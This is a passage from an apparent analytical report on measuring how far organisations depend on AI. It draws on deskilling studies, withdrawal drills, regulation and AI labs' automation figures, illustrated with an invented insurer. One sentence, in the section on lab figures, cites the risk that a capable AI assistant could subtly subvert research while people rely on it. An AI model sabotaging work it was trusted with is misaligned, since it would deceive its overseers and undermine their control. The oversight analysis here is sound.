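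The drift rate is a poor measure of never-skilling, because almost all beginners improve. Suppose a group of newcomers trained with the AI goes from 60% to 75% unaided in its first year, a drift rate of +15 points. If earlier recruits who trained without AI had reached 84% by the same stage, the new group is nine points behind. The organisation should therefore compare newcomers with other newcomers at the same stage, and veterans with their own earlier scores. Records of AI use can't replace either comparison because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, they show people using existing skills far more readily than they show people forming new ones.

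Evidence from colonoscopy is fairly encouraging about newcomers. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who trained conventionally, but the study covered only six doctors. The seven inexperienced doctors in Pedersen and colleagues' trial found more polyps while using AI, and their detection rate after it was removed was not significantly different from their starting rate. More than a year passed between the first and last phases, so one might have expected some of them to improve anyway.

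Experiments with other tasks are less encouraging. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants had a chatbot for 12 fraction problems and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

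Part of that gap came from how the researchers chose whose results to count. They excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 with AI. When Liu and colleagues used an unaided pretest instead in the second experiment, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. An insurer would repeat the first experiment's mistake if it tested only adjusters with good recent results, because the AI may be the reason for those results.

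The third experiment, on reading comprehension, again used a pretest and found a gap between the groups, 76% versus 89%. People who had lost the AI skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% among those who never had it.

The participants probably missed some practice and, having got used to instant answers, became less willing to make an effort. They also earned nothing extra for being right. These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so they can hardly have forgotten school arithmetic. The insurer's adjusters may also be less willing to make an effort on their first morning without the AI, so a low score that day could reflect poor motivation as well as poor skill. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

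### Learning to code with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied something closer to learning at work. They randomly assigned 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience, to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, which was new to the programmers. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

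These programmers were experienced but new to Trio, so whether someone counts as a newcomer or a veteran depends on the task. An adjuster who has handled house-fire claims for 20 years may be new to claims about hacked computers.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. Average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 39% in the three where people left most of the thinking to the AI, and from 65% to 86% in the three where they asked for explanations or worked to understand the code. However, the participants chose how to use the AI, so the more capable or curious ones may have chosen the higher-scoring patterns.

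A later study of 55 programming students, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), found a similar contrast between producing work and learning from it. Students with AI scored 89% on a coding task, compared with 69% for those without. On a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group scored 41% and the others 53%. In a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall a single line of the code, compared with 4% of the others.

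The average loss across studies is much smaller. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of people learning to program. When learners could not use AI in the final exam, those who had studied with it did about as well as those who had not, with a difference of −0.06 standard deviations (95% interval −0.36 to 0.24). When those who had studied with AI could also use it in the exam, they scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than the others. An insurer that let trainees use AI in their final assessment could easily overestimate what they can do without it.

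Some losses of skill may be easy to prevent. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Those who saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning asked for fewer answers and did better on a later unaided test. Awarding points for using less help had no detectable effect on requests for answers or test scores.

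Professional exams might show the insurer, at little cost, how some of its staff perform without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, and checked which of them qualified for two supervised international contests that ban it. The results were consistent with people qualifying if they used AI to support their practice, but not if they used it instead of practising. The insurer could track its adjusters' results in supervised exams, although people who choose to sit an exam may not be typical of the staff.

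### From individual skill to the organisation's

Randomised trials show that people who use AI can learn less from a task, at least in the short term. The evidence that AI erodes long-established skills is weaker and still comes largely from one disputed study. Even if individuals were shown to lose skills, the organisation would not necessarily lose the same amount of capability.

An organisation can lose less ability than the fall in its average score suggests. Suppose the average of 30 adjusters falls from 88% to 85% because ten of them drop to 79% and the other twenty stay at 88%. Without the AI, the insurer could send disputed claims to the twenty and have them check the others' refusals. If all 30 had dropped to 85%, it would have no stronger group to do this. The insurer should therefore report the spread of scores as well as the average.

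An organisation can also lose abilities that tests of individual staff don't measure. Rohde argues that an organisation's capability includes diagnosing unfamiliar failures, understanding the history of its systems and training the next generation. All 30 adjusters might still score 88% after the last person who knew how to distribute claims without the AI had retired. Each adjuster could still settle a claim, but if the AI stopped, nobody would know which claims to give them.

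## Testing whether the organisation can carry on without the AI

In a withdrawal drill, the organisation switches off the AI under controlled conditions and measures how much work still gets done. The drill tests a whole service rather than individual staff. It is the most direct test of dependence, but it covers only the kind and length of withdrawal tried.

### Running a withdrawal drill

The insurer first chooses a service, here settling claims, and decides how much disruption its customers could tolerate. UK financial regulators call this limit an impact tolerance. Suppose the directors accept a backlog of up to 2,000 claims on top of those normally in progress. They should set the limit before the drill, because afterwards they would be tempted to pick one that the results met.

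Staff then list every AI tool that has to be turned off. Turning off the recommendations but leaving on the AI that sorts the post would test a milder loss than a supplier failure would cause. Employees may also use chatbots on their own phones. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked people to work for four days without language models and offered blocking software to those who found it hard to abstain.

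Old AI output can make staff look more capable than they are. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that after an organisation removes an AI system, the system's categories, scores and routines persist in the organisation's records and habits. If half of the claims in the drill already have an AI summary on file, staff still have the AI's help with those claims. The insurer should use claims that arrive after the switch-off.

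Starting small is safest. Managers can first talk through the plan on paper, then try it on closed claims, then send a tenth of new claims to three of the 30 adjusters for a month. This small trial helps measure speed and accuracy, but only a full drill can show whether the one person who allocates claims by hand could do so for all 10,000. The insurer also needs a rule for stopping early, for instance if an urgent claim has waited more than a day.

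Each day, staff record how many claims arrived, how many they settled and how long customers waited. A panel checks a sample for errors. After the AI is back in use, staff keep recording these figures until the backlog has gone.

Dustin Engel, a consultant quoted in *If Your AI Tools Disappeared Tomorrow, Would Anyone Notice?* (Barry, 2026), recommends a similar test on five to ten workflows that affect revenue, risk or customers. The article gives no results from companies that have tried it.

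### Retained capacity

Suppose the drill finds that staff alone settle 3,500 claims a month. The insurer's retained capacity is then:

volume without the AI ÷ normal volume = 3,500 ÷ 10,000 = 35%

Adjusters already handle 3,000 claims a month, so they could absorb only 500 of the 7,000 that the AI now settles alone. The other 6,500 would join the backlog, at about 217 a day. The insurer can work out how long it has before it passes its limit:

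days until the limit = 30 × tolerable backlog ÷ (claims arriving per month − claims settled per month) = 30 × 2,000 ÷ 6,500 ≈ 9

Another firm with the same number of claims and the same 4% AI-free share could have a retained capacity of 90%, perhaps because it had kept more adjusters and a simpler manual process. Its backlog would grow by 1,000 claims a month and reach 2,000 in two months.

The nine-day figure also depends on how many claims arrive. If a storm brought in 15,000 claims in a month, the insurer would pass its limit in about five days.

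Retained capacity should be reported with an error rate. If staff were right 88% of the time, as in the blind paired test, 420 of the 3,500 settlements would be wrong. Staff might make more errors under the pressure of a growing backlog.

The disruption continues after the AI comes back. In a 19-day outage, the backlog would reach about 4,100 claims. If the insurer could then settle 12,000 claims a month while 10,000 new ones arrived, it would need about two months to clear the backlog. The backlog would stay above the limit for about six weeks, more than twice as long as the outage.

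### Replacing the AI with another model or with people

So far the example has assumed that only people can take over from the AI. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) offers a framework for financial firms that also covers switching to another model. It sorts each use of AI by criticality, meaning how badly its failure would damage an important service, and by substitutability, which has three classes. A use of AI is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable time and effort. It is degradable if the service could continue within its impact tolerance in a reduced form or without AI. It is irreducible if there is no workable fallback.

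| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to make the AI replaceable |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it and watch for growing importance |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring |

The insurer's tier depends on how long the AI is unavailable. For the first nine days, staff can keep the backlog within the limit, which puts the insurer in Tier 2. After that it is in Tier 1, unless it has connected another model. The backlog stops growing at about 1,100 claims if connecting one takes five days, but reaches 4,550 if it takes three weeks. The insurer should therefore time a switch to another model in a separate drill, and run the replacement on the claims from the blind paired test to see whether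 it is as accurate.

Shelby acknowledges that the grid is qualitative and suggests developing a score from the time and effort a substitution takes. The framework comes with three invented examples rather than results from firms that have used it.

People are the fallback that firms most often name, and Shelby warns that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". The firm has to employ enough people, keep them competent and let them practise. In one of Shelby's examples, an AI assistant that answers customers' first questions belongs in Tier 2 as long as the firm's contact centre is big enough to take over. If managers cut the contact centre to save money, the assistant moves towards Tier 1 even though nobody has changed the AI. The insurer's continuity plan might state that adjusters will settle all claims by hand, but at the pace measured in the drill that would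 take about 86 adjusters, and the insurer has 30.

Drills on single services can also miss problems caused by a shared provider. Suppose the insurer plans to borrow staff from its call centre, which would raise its retained capacity to 50%. If the same provider also runs the chatbot on the insurer's website, both systems would fail together, customers would start to phone, and the call centre would have no staff to spare. Shelby recommends assessing each provider across all the services that use it, because several minor uses can add up to a critical one.

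Having two AI providers helps less if both rent computers from the same cloud company. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at AI companies and related technology firms. Of the AI model disruptions with a stated cause, 27% came from cloud services the AI company relied on. But 95% of the companies' status reports gave no cause, so the true proportion could be quite different.

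### Failures without an outage

An AI system can also fail while it is still running. In what Shelby calls silent degradation, the system keeps answering on time and in the right format, but more of its answers are wrong. This can happen when the supplier changes the model or when the cases change. If the accuracy of the insurer's AI fell from 94% to 85%, wrong decisions among the 7,000 automated claims would rise from 420 to 1,050 a month. An outage drill would not detect this, because it tests what happens once everyone knows the AI is unavailable.

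To prepare for silent degradation, the insurer has to decide in advance how inaccurate the AI may become before staff treat it as failed. The insurer can then test the system every week on 500 claims with known answers. A fall to 85% accuracy would be obvious at once, but a fall to 93% could easily be chance. To test the monitoring, a technician could feed deliberately worsened answers into a copy of the system and time how long the monitoring team takes to notice and start the fallback. Shelby notes that monitoring is harder when the model belongs to an outside company, which may change the version without telling its customers.

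### What regulators require

Financial regulators already require tests of this kind, though not specifically for AI. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* requires a firm to identify its important business services, set an impact tolerance for each and be able to stay within it during a "severe but plausible" disruption. The firm must also document the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service needs.

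The firm must then test itself against a range of scenarios. Under the FCA's guidance, these should include the loss of key people, critical services from other companies and the underlying technology. Firms must repeat the tests regularly, and also after material changes to the business or improvements that followed an earlier test. They must correct the weaknesses they find, and the FCA expects them to report any failure to stay within a tolerance. The rules let each firm set its own tolerance, so the insurer would have to justify its limit of 2,000 claims in writing. Under the guidance, firms should also allow for peak demand, which for an insurer would include the month after a storm.

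The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and covers all but the smallest insurers. The text published by the Council of the EU requires financial firms to manage their technology risks, including those from suppliers, report major incidents and test their resilience. Firms must test continuity plans for the systems behind all their functions at least once a year, and again after substantive changes to systems that support critical or important functions, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. A more detailed regulation, the EU's *Article 25 Testing of the ICT business continuity plans* (2024), requires firms to use these tests to assess whether critical or important functions can continue.

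DORA's definition of concentration risk is close to what dependence means here. It covers reliance on one or more related suppliers whose failure could endanger a firm's critical or important functions. Neither DORA nor the FCA's rules set a minimum capacity that a firm must retain.

Supervisors know fairly little about how far firms depend on AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Only a few of the 28 respondents reported asking firms how critical their AI applications were. The FSB suggests indicators of AI suppliers' criticality, concentration, substitutability and importance to the whole financial system. An insurer that had run its drills could report criticality as the days until it passes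 its limit, concentration as the number of important services that use each provider, and substitutability as the time it needed to switch.

### What happened when AI became unavailable

The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was a test of how easily people could replace one model with another. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who had used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. All worked on GitHub, where programmers submit changes to shared code.

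The Fable users switched within a day. The share of their submissions that named Fable 5 fell from 82% to under 1%, and about three-quarters named Opus 4.8 instead. Projects accepted submissions within a week only 1.4 percentage points more often when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). The developers didn't slow down either, making 4.8 submissions a day before Fable 5 came out and 5.0 while it was suspended.

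These developers had Fable 5 for only three days before they lost it, hardly long enough to become dependent on it. The acceptance rate is also a crude measure, because it was already above 90% and, in a sample that Hua examined, 95% of submissions had been accepted by the people who wrote them. The study is good evidence that developers could move to a somewhat weaker model from the same company. It doesn't show how they would have managed without any AI, and it didn't examine the effects of losing Mythos 5.

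Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 was closer to a complete loss, although ChatGPT was then only four months old and far less capable than today's models. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian GitHub users were less likely to release software on the first two business days of the ban, but quickly recovered. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) describes a later analysis that found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of work. Developers closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or other tasks), but less experienced developers produced more and better work during the ban. Some developers may have recovered by getting round the ban, so the results don't necessarily show how well they worked without ChatGPT.

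Outages since then have had larger effects on some kinds of work. Wu studied automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both new trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level (95% interval 49% to 92%). It was 66% two days after the outage and 123% the day after that, although this rise could be due to chance.

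Programs already in operation were mostly unaffected. During AI outages, they carried out arbitrage trades, which exploit differences in price, at 99% of the usual rate. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral fell, but Wu could not establish why. This overall pattern probably arises because traders use AI to write their programs, but the programs don't consult it when they trade. Similarly, if an insurer uses AI to draft rules that ordinary software applies, claims might continue as normal during a short drill, but staff would struggle to change the rules.

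### Why a short outage can mislead

People can hide the effect of a short outage by postponing work. Oh and colleagues studied ten frequent users of language models, mostly students and young professionals in South Korea, during four days without AI. Some postponed tasks until the study was over, dropped tasks or accepted a lower standard of work. One said they would not have taken part if they had had a coding assignment that week. The study was small and relied on diaries and interviews, but it shows why an organisation has to count postponed and abandoned work as well as finished work.

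A short outage can also exaggerate the loss. Participants misjudged how long tasks would take and found ordinary web searches laborious, but these problems might fade with practice. At the insurer, staff might settle only 60 claims on the first day because nobody knows how to share them out. They might then work overtime and settle 150 a day for the rest of the week, before tiring and falling back to 117. Compared with the usual 333 a day, retained capacity would be 18% in a one-day drill and 41% in a one-week drill, whereas the level staff could sustain is 35%.

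Workers may keep some of the benefit of AI after they lose access to it. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace when it went down. They had apparently learned better ways of working. But if the assistant never came back, their employer might lose that benefit as new agents who had never used it replaced them.

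Permanent withdrawals tell us more about lasting dependence, but researchers have documented few of them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied an accounting firm that lost software it had used to automate part of its work. Frimpong cites their research to argue that human skills don't simply return when a system is removed, because the organisation may lack skilled staff, unwritten know-how and confidence in its own judgement. That case involved one firm and ordinary software, so it can't show how long an insurer would take to recover from losing its AI.

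The insurer can make its own estimate from the drill and its hiring records. At 117 claims each per month, it would need 56 more adjusters to settle all 10,000 claims by hand. If it could recruit and train ten a month, and they worked as fast as the current staff, it would return to its usual rate after about six months. By then, the backlog would have reached about 21,500 claims.

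## Reading the figures that organisations already publish

Outsiders seldom see the results of a withdrawal drill. They see figures from logs and surveys, such as the share of code that AI writes or the share of firms that use AI. To tell whether a figure is evidence of use, reliance or dependence, a reader needs to know what the organisation counted, what it divided the count by and who did the counting.

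AI laboratories are the best-documented case because some now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. They publish these figures mainly because AI that helps build its successors could speed up AI progress. Almost all of the figures describe AI use, and they can overstate or understate dependence.

### Measures proposed for AI laboratories

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how much AI research is automated by AI and whether people can still oversee it. The metrics most relevant here cover high-stakes decisions, researchers' time, defects in AI-generated work, and what AI is allowed to do.

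To track high-stakes decisions, a laboratory would first list the kinds it makes, such as starting a large training run, dividing computing power among teams or releasing a model. Each time it made such a decision, the researchers involved would fill in a short survey as part of the sign-off. They would tick boxes to show whether AI generated the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, flagged a risk that changed the decision, or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how people oversaw it.

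This is more precise than the proposal by Kulveit and colleagues to count major decisions made "primarily" by AI, because the company names the decisions in advance and records several levels of AI input. But Chan and colleagues warn that the ratings would be subjective, and that researchers might understate the AI's part to protect their reputations. The survey also wouldn't show whether the decisions were good. The insurer could use a similar form whenever its directors change which claims the AI may settle alone.

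To measure how researchers spend their time, software would classify what each person has on screen into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing AI and reviewing its output. The company would report the mean and median share of time spent on each. Suppose a researcher used to spend 60% of the week writing code, and now spends 20% on that and 40% directing and checking AI. AI has clearly taken over some of the work, but the record doesn't show whether the researcher could take it back. Chan and colleagues add that the software would miss thinking done away from the computer, and that an hour of reviewing may take more mental effort than an hour of writing code. Shares of time can also change because the company's priorities have changed, and employees may object to the tracking.

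To check past oversight, the company would randomly sample AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. For each item, it would record whether a person had reviewed it, how much AI had helped with the review, what defects were found, how serious they were and when they were found. It would then report, for each level of review, the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find.

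These results would need careful reading. If 6% of closely reviewed code changes had known defects and only 2% of the others did, close review might have found more of them, or the company might have sent its riskiest changes to the most careful reviewers. Chan and colleagues also point out that companies may define defects differently, and that one may count a quick glance as a review while another counts only a detailed audit. Existing checks may also be better at catching human errors than AI ones. Seeded errors would avoid some of these problems, because the company would know how many there were to find.

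A permission list is easier to produce. It sets out which actions AI may take, such as changing live code or starting a training run, and what human approval each one needs. But practice may differ from the list. A company might grant exceptions freely, or its staff might approve requests without reading them. The list also doesn't account for how reliable the AI is.

Companies would collect most of these data themselves, and Chan and colleagues note that a company could understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that independent organisations corroborate the results. They also warn that a laboratory could automate almost every task and still be held up by one task that needs people, such as setting the direction of research. Automating that last task would barely change the metrics but might greatly speed up the work.

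The metric that comes closest to measuring dependence is a randomised comparison of people alone, AI alone and people working with AI on the same research tasks. The difference in performance between people with AI and people without it is how much would be lost on those tasks if the AI were withdrawn. However, skilled participants are expensive, and the result depends on which tasks the researchers choose and how expert the participants are. A trial of separate tasks also can't show how a whole laboratory would cope without AI for six months.

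### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. One person could reach that total by running four agents at once for a little over six hours.

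Running time doesn't measure output, so the ratio of 3.1 doesn't mean that AI does 76% (3.1 ÷ 4.1) of the research. If a faster model did the same tasks in half the time, the ratio would fall to about 1.6, although the AI would be doing just as much work.

The same measure would make the invented insurer seem to hardly use AI. Suppose its AI spends two minutes on each of the month's 10,000 claims. That is 333 hours, or about 42 agent-workdays. Its 30 adjusters work a total of 600 days in a month of 20 working days, so the ratio is 42 ÷ 600 = 0.07. Yet when the insurer switched off its AI in the drill, it could settle only 35% of its claims.

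The denominator also needs checking, because OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The ratio is also an aggregate, so a few people may account for much of it. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000 worth.

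OpenAI, which sells agents, did the counting itself and repeated the figure in *The work now within reach*, an essay on what businesses can gain from AI. That is a reason to look for outside checks, not to assume that the number is wrong. OpenAI says that some of its measures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely they track research progress. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) also considers it hard to compare AI's contributions to AI research with human effort, and notes that successes are more likely to be reported than failures.

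OpenAI's data on individual tasks are more informative. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a list of more than sixty research tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, and advice to abandon a project takes far fewer tokens than a program does. Planning could therefore have a large influence on what the laboratory does despite its small share of tokens. Epoch AI avoids this problem by rating how far AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5, though it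 calls its ratings "quite subjective".

The same post includes an anecdote that is more directly relevant to dependence. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as people turned to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on other improvements. If the agents became unavailable, researchers who had relied on that team's sessions would have neither form of help, at least until somebody restarted the office hours.

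OpenAI also describes something that resembles a withdrawal test. On 7 August it imposed security restrictions on work involving its Astra model. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. However, the restrictions applied to the model that researchers were studying, not to all the agents that helped them. The data also show only where the computing power went, and the replacement experiments may have been less useful.

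### Google's 88% and the share of code written by AI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People may have written very little of that code. An engineer can steer a change without typing any of it, for example by telling an AI what to build, rejecting its first attempt and accepting its second.

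The figure is therefore compatible with the reported share of code that AI writes. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) report that Google's share was 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, with engineers reviewing the results. Suppose a company makes 100 code changes of 100 lines each. AI writes all 1,200 lines of 12 changes without guidance, and 6,300 of the 8,800 lines in the other 88. AI has then written 75% of the code, and people have taken part in 88% of the changes.

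Companies' figures for AI's share of their code are hard to compare. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Microsoft's chief executive in April 2025 put the share at 20% to 30% in some of its projects, and that Meta aimed for AI agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups. Microsoft's figure covers selected projects, while Meta's is a target and counts assistance as well as writing.

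EconoTimes also cites a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their code in 2025. An average across people can differ greatly from the share of all code. If one developer produces 10,000 lines, 90% of them with AI, and another produces 1,000 lines, 10% with AI, the average developer's share is 50% but the share of all lines is 83%.

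| Figure | What it counts | Divided by | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 3.1 | Agent running time | Human working time | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, 88% | Code changes needing human steering or contribution | All code changes | Google DeepMind |
| Google, 75% | New code generated by AI | All new code | Google |
| Sonar survey, 42% | Code that AI generated or significantly assisted | Each respondent's code | Respondents, by estimate |

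All four figures can be true at once because they have different numerators and denominators. The 88% comes closest to measuring who does the work, since it implies that AI handled about 12% of changes without a person steering or contributing. None of the figures measures how often people accept incorrect AI output.

### Why these figures don't give the loss

The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives its main finding on this subject as "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), published by The News International, reports that in November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true, even though they seem to conflict.

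An organisation can depend on AI even if its rate of progress hasn't increased. Suppose a laboratory made ten improvements a month two years ago and makes ten a month now. If the easy improvements have run out, its people might manage only six a month without AI, so losing AI would cut the laboratory's progress by 40%.

Faster work does not prove that an organisation depends heavily on AI either. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work records, including code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With AI agents, the delay was in code review, which took longer and led to more revisions. Such a firm would lose a lot of coding speed without its agents, but its output might fall by less.

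Even the gain in output would be only a rough guide to what a firm would lose by giving up AI. Chen and Stratton measured what changed when firms adopted AI, and a firm's staff and skills might be different by the time it stopped using it.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* uses "dependence" in another sense. It lists "Systemic Dependence on Untrusted Systems" among the risks of using AI for AI research. The concern is that a capable assistant could subtly subvert the work while people rely on it. A laboratory that could manage well without AI would still be exposed to this risk for as long as it kept using the AI.

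### Surveys of ordinary firms

Firms outside the AI industry publish less about their own use of AI, so surveys are the main source. Official business surveys usually record whether a firm uses AI at all. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, reported that 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025. Such a survey would count the insurer and a bakery chain that had AI design its posters as one user each.

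The Bank of England and the FCA asked a more useful question in their survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Firms reported that 55% of their AI use cases involved some automated decision-making, and that only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey is now old for such a fast-moving subject, but the main difficulty is that these are percentages of use cases. A use case is a purpose for which a firm uses AI, and it may cover three decisions a year or a million. If the insurer had 50 use cases and only one was fully autonomous, it would report 2%, even if that one system settled 7,000 of its 10,000 claims.

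Other researchers have asked staff how much autonomy they would accept. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, surveyed software developers at Microsoft. They sorted the written answers into five levels:

1. AI has no role.
2. AI makes suggestions, but the developer does the work.
3. AI does the work, but a developer must approve it.
4. AI decides and acts unless a developer stops it.
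5. AI decides and acts with little or no human involvement.

Most developers accepted AI working under their oversight. They were least willing to give it autonomy in design, in work with other people and in tasks central to their professional identity. Developers who felt accountable for a task were less likely to let AI do it for them. Those who found a task demanding were more willing to let AI make the decisions, even though mistakes may be hardest to spot in demanding tasks.

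Choudhuri and colleagues asked developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle, so these answers describe preferences rather than practice. They emailed 8,000 people, received 1,193 responses and kept 448. They dropped 412 of the others because the written answers had too little content, so the results may overrepresent people with strong views about AI. Microsoft's developers may also be unusually comfortable with AI.

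The insurer could put the same questions to its adjusters and compare the answers with its logs. It might find that the AI refuses hundreds of claims a month on its own, even though most adjusters want a person to approve every refusal. That would be important for the directors to know, but they still wouldn't know how many claims the company could settle without the AI.

### Conversation logs

AI companies' records contain information that their customers can't get from their own surveys. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using a method designed to protect users' privacy. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and found that fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to do so. The rate was higher in conversations about personal matters such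 as relationships.

Logs like these show what people ask for, how much of a task they hand over and whether they question the answer. They can reveal patterns that people wouldn't report in a survey, such as repeatedly asking an AI what to do. But a conversation seldom shows what the person did next, so Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm.

The provider sees even less of a decision made at an organisation. Suppose an adjuster pastes a medical report into a chatbot, receives advice to refuse the claim and closes the window. The adjuster might follow the advice, ignore it or pass the file to a supervisor who pays the claim. The provider's log would be the same in all three cases. It would also omit claims that staff settled without the chatbot, so the provider couldn't calculate the share settled without AI.

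The insurer could fill some of these gaps by matching each conversation to a claim number and a final settlement. It would then know which decisions followed the advice, though not what the adjuster would have decided without it.

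## Checking that a measure measures dependence

Suppose the insurer's staff combine several figures into a dependence score for each team. Before the directors act on it, they need to know whether two people scoring the same team would get the same result, whether the score covers the decisions that matter, and whether it tracks dependence or just AI use. Most importantly, they need to know whether it predicts what a team would lose without the AI. It makes sense to check in that order, because the last test costs by far the most and would be a waste of money on a score that had already failed a simpler one.

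The methods come from psychology and education, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly. Peh and colleagues apply them to work tests in which candidates may use AI. They stress that validity is a property of a particular interpretation of a score, not of the test that produced it, so the insurer has to judge validity separately for each purpose.

### Repeatability

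Suppose two auditors independently label the same 200 decisions as AI-free or not.

| | Auditor B: AI-free | Auditor B: not AI-free |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor A: AI-free | 4 | 8 |
| Auditor A: not AI-free | 8 | 180 |

They agree on 184 decisions, or 92%. That sounds reassuring, but each auditor called only 12 decisions AI-free, and two people who handed out 12 such labels at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

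kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each of the two auditors labels 6% of decisions "AI-free" and 94% "not AI-free". By chance, both would choose "AI-free" 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of the time and "not AI-free" 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the time, so chance agreement is about 88.7%. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The auditors agree on 92.0% of decisions, so kappa is (0.920 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

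When one auditor labels a decision AI-free, the other agrees only 4 times in 12. Comparing their totals would not have revealed this disagreement, because both would report an AI-free share of 6%.

Kappa depends on how common the label is. If the auditors still agreed on 184 decisions but half of all decisions were AI-free, kappa would be 0.84 instead of 0.29. Two companies with different AI-free shares therefore can't use it to compare their auditors. The 0.29 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.54, because so few decisions were AI-free. The insurer should publish all four counts and repeat the exercise on a sample that includes more of the claims logged as untouched by AI. The auditors should also review the 16 disputed decisions together, in case most of them come from a single ambiguity in the definition.

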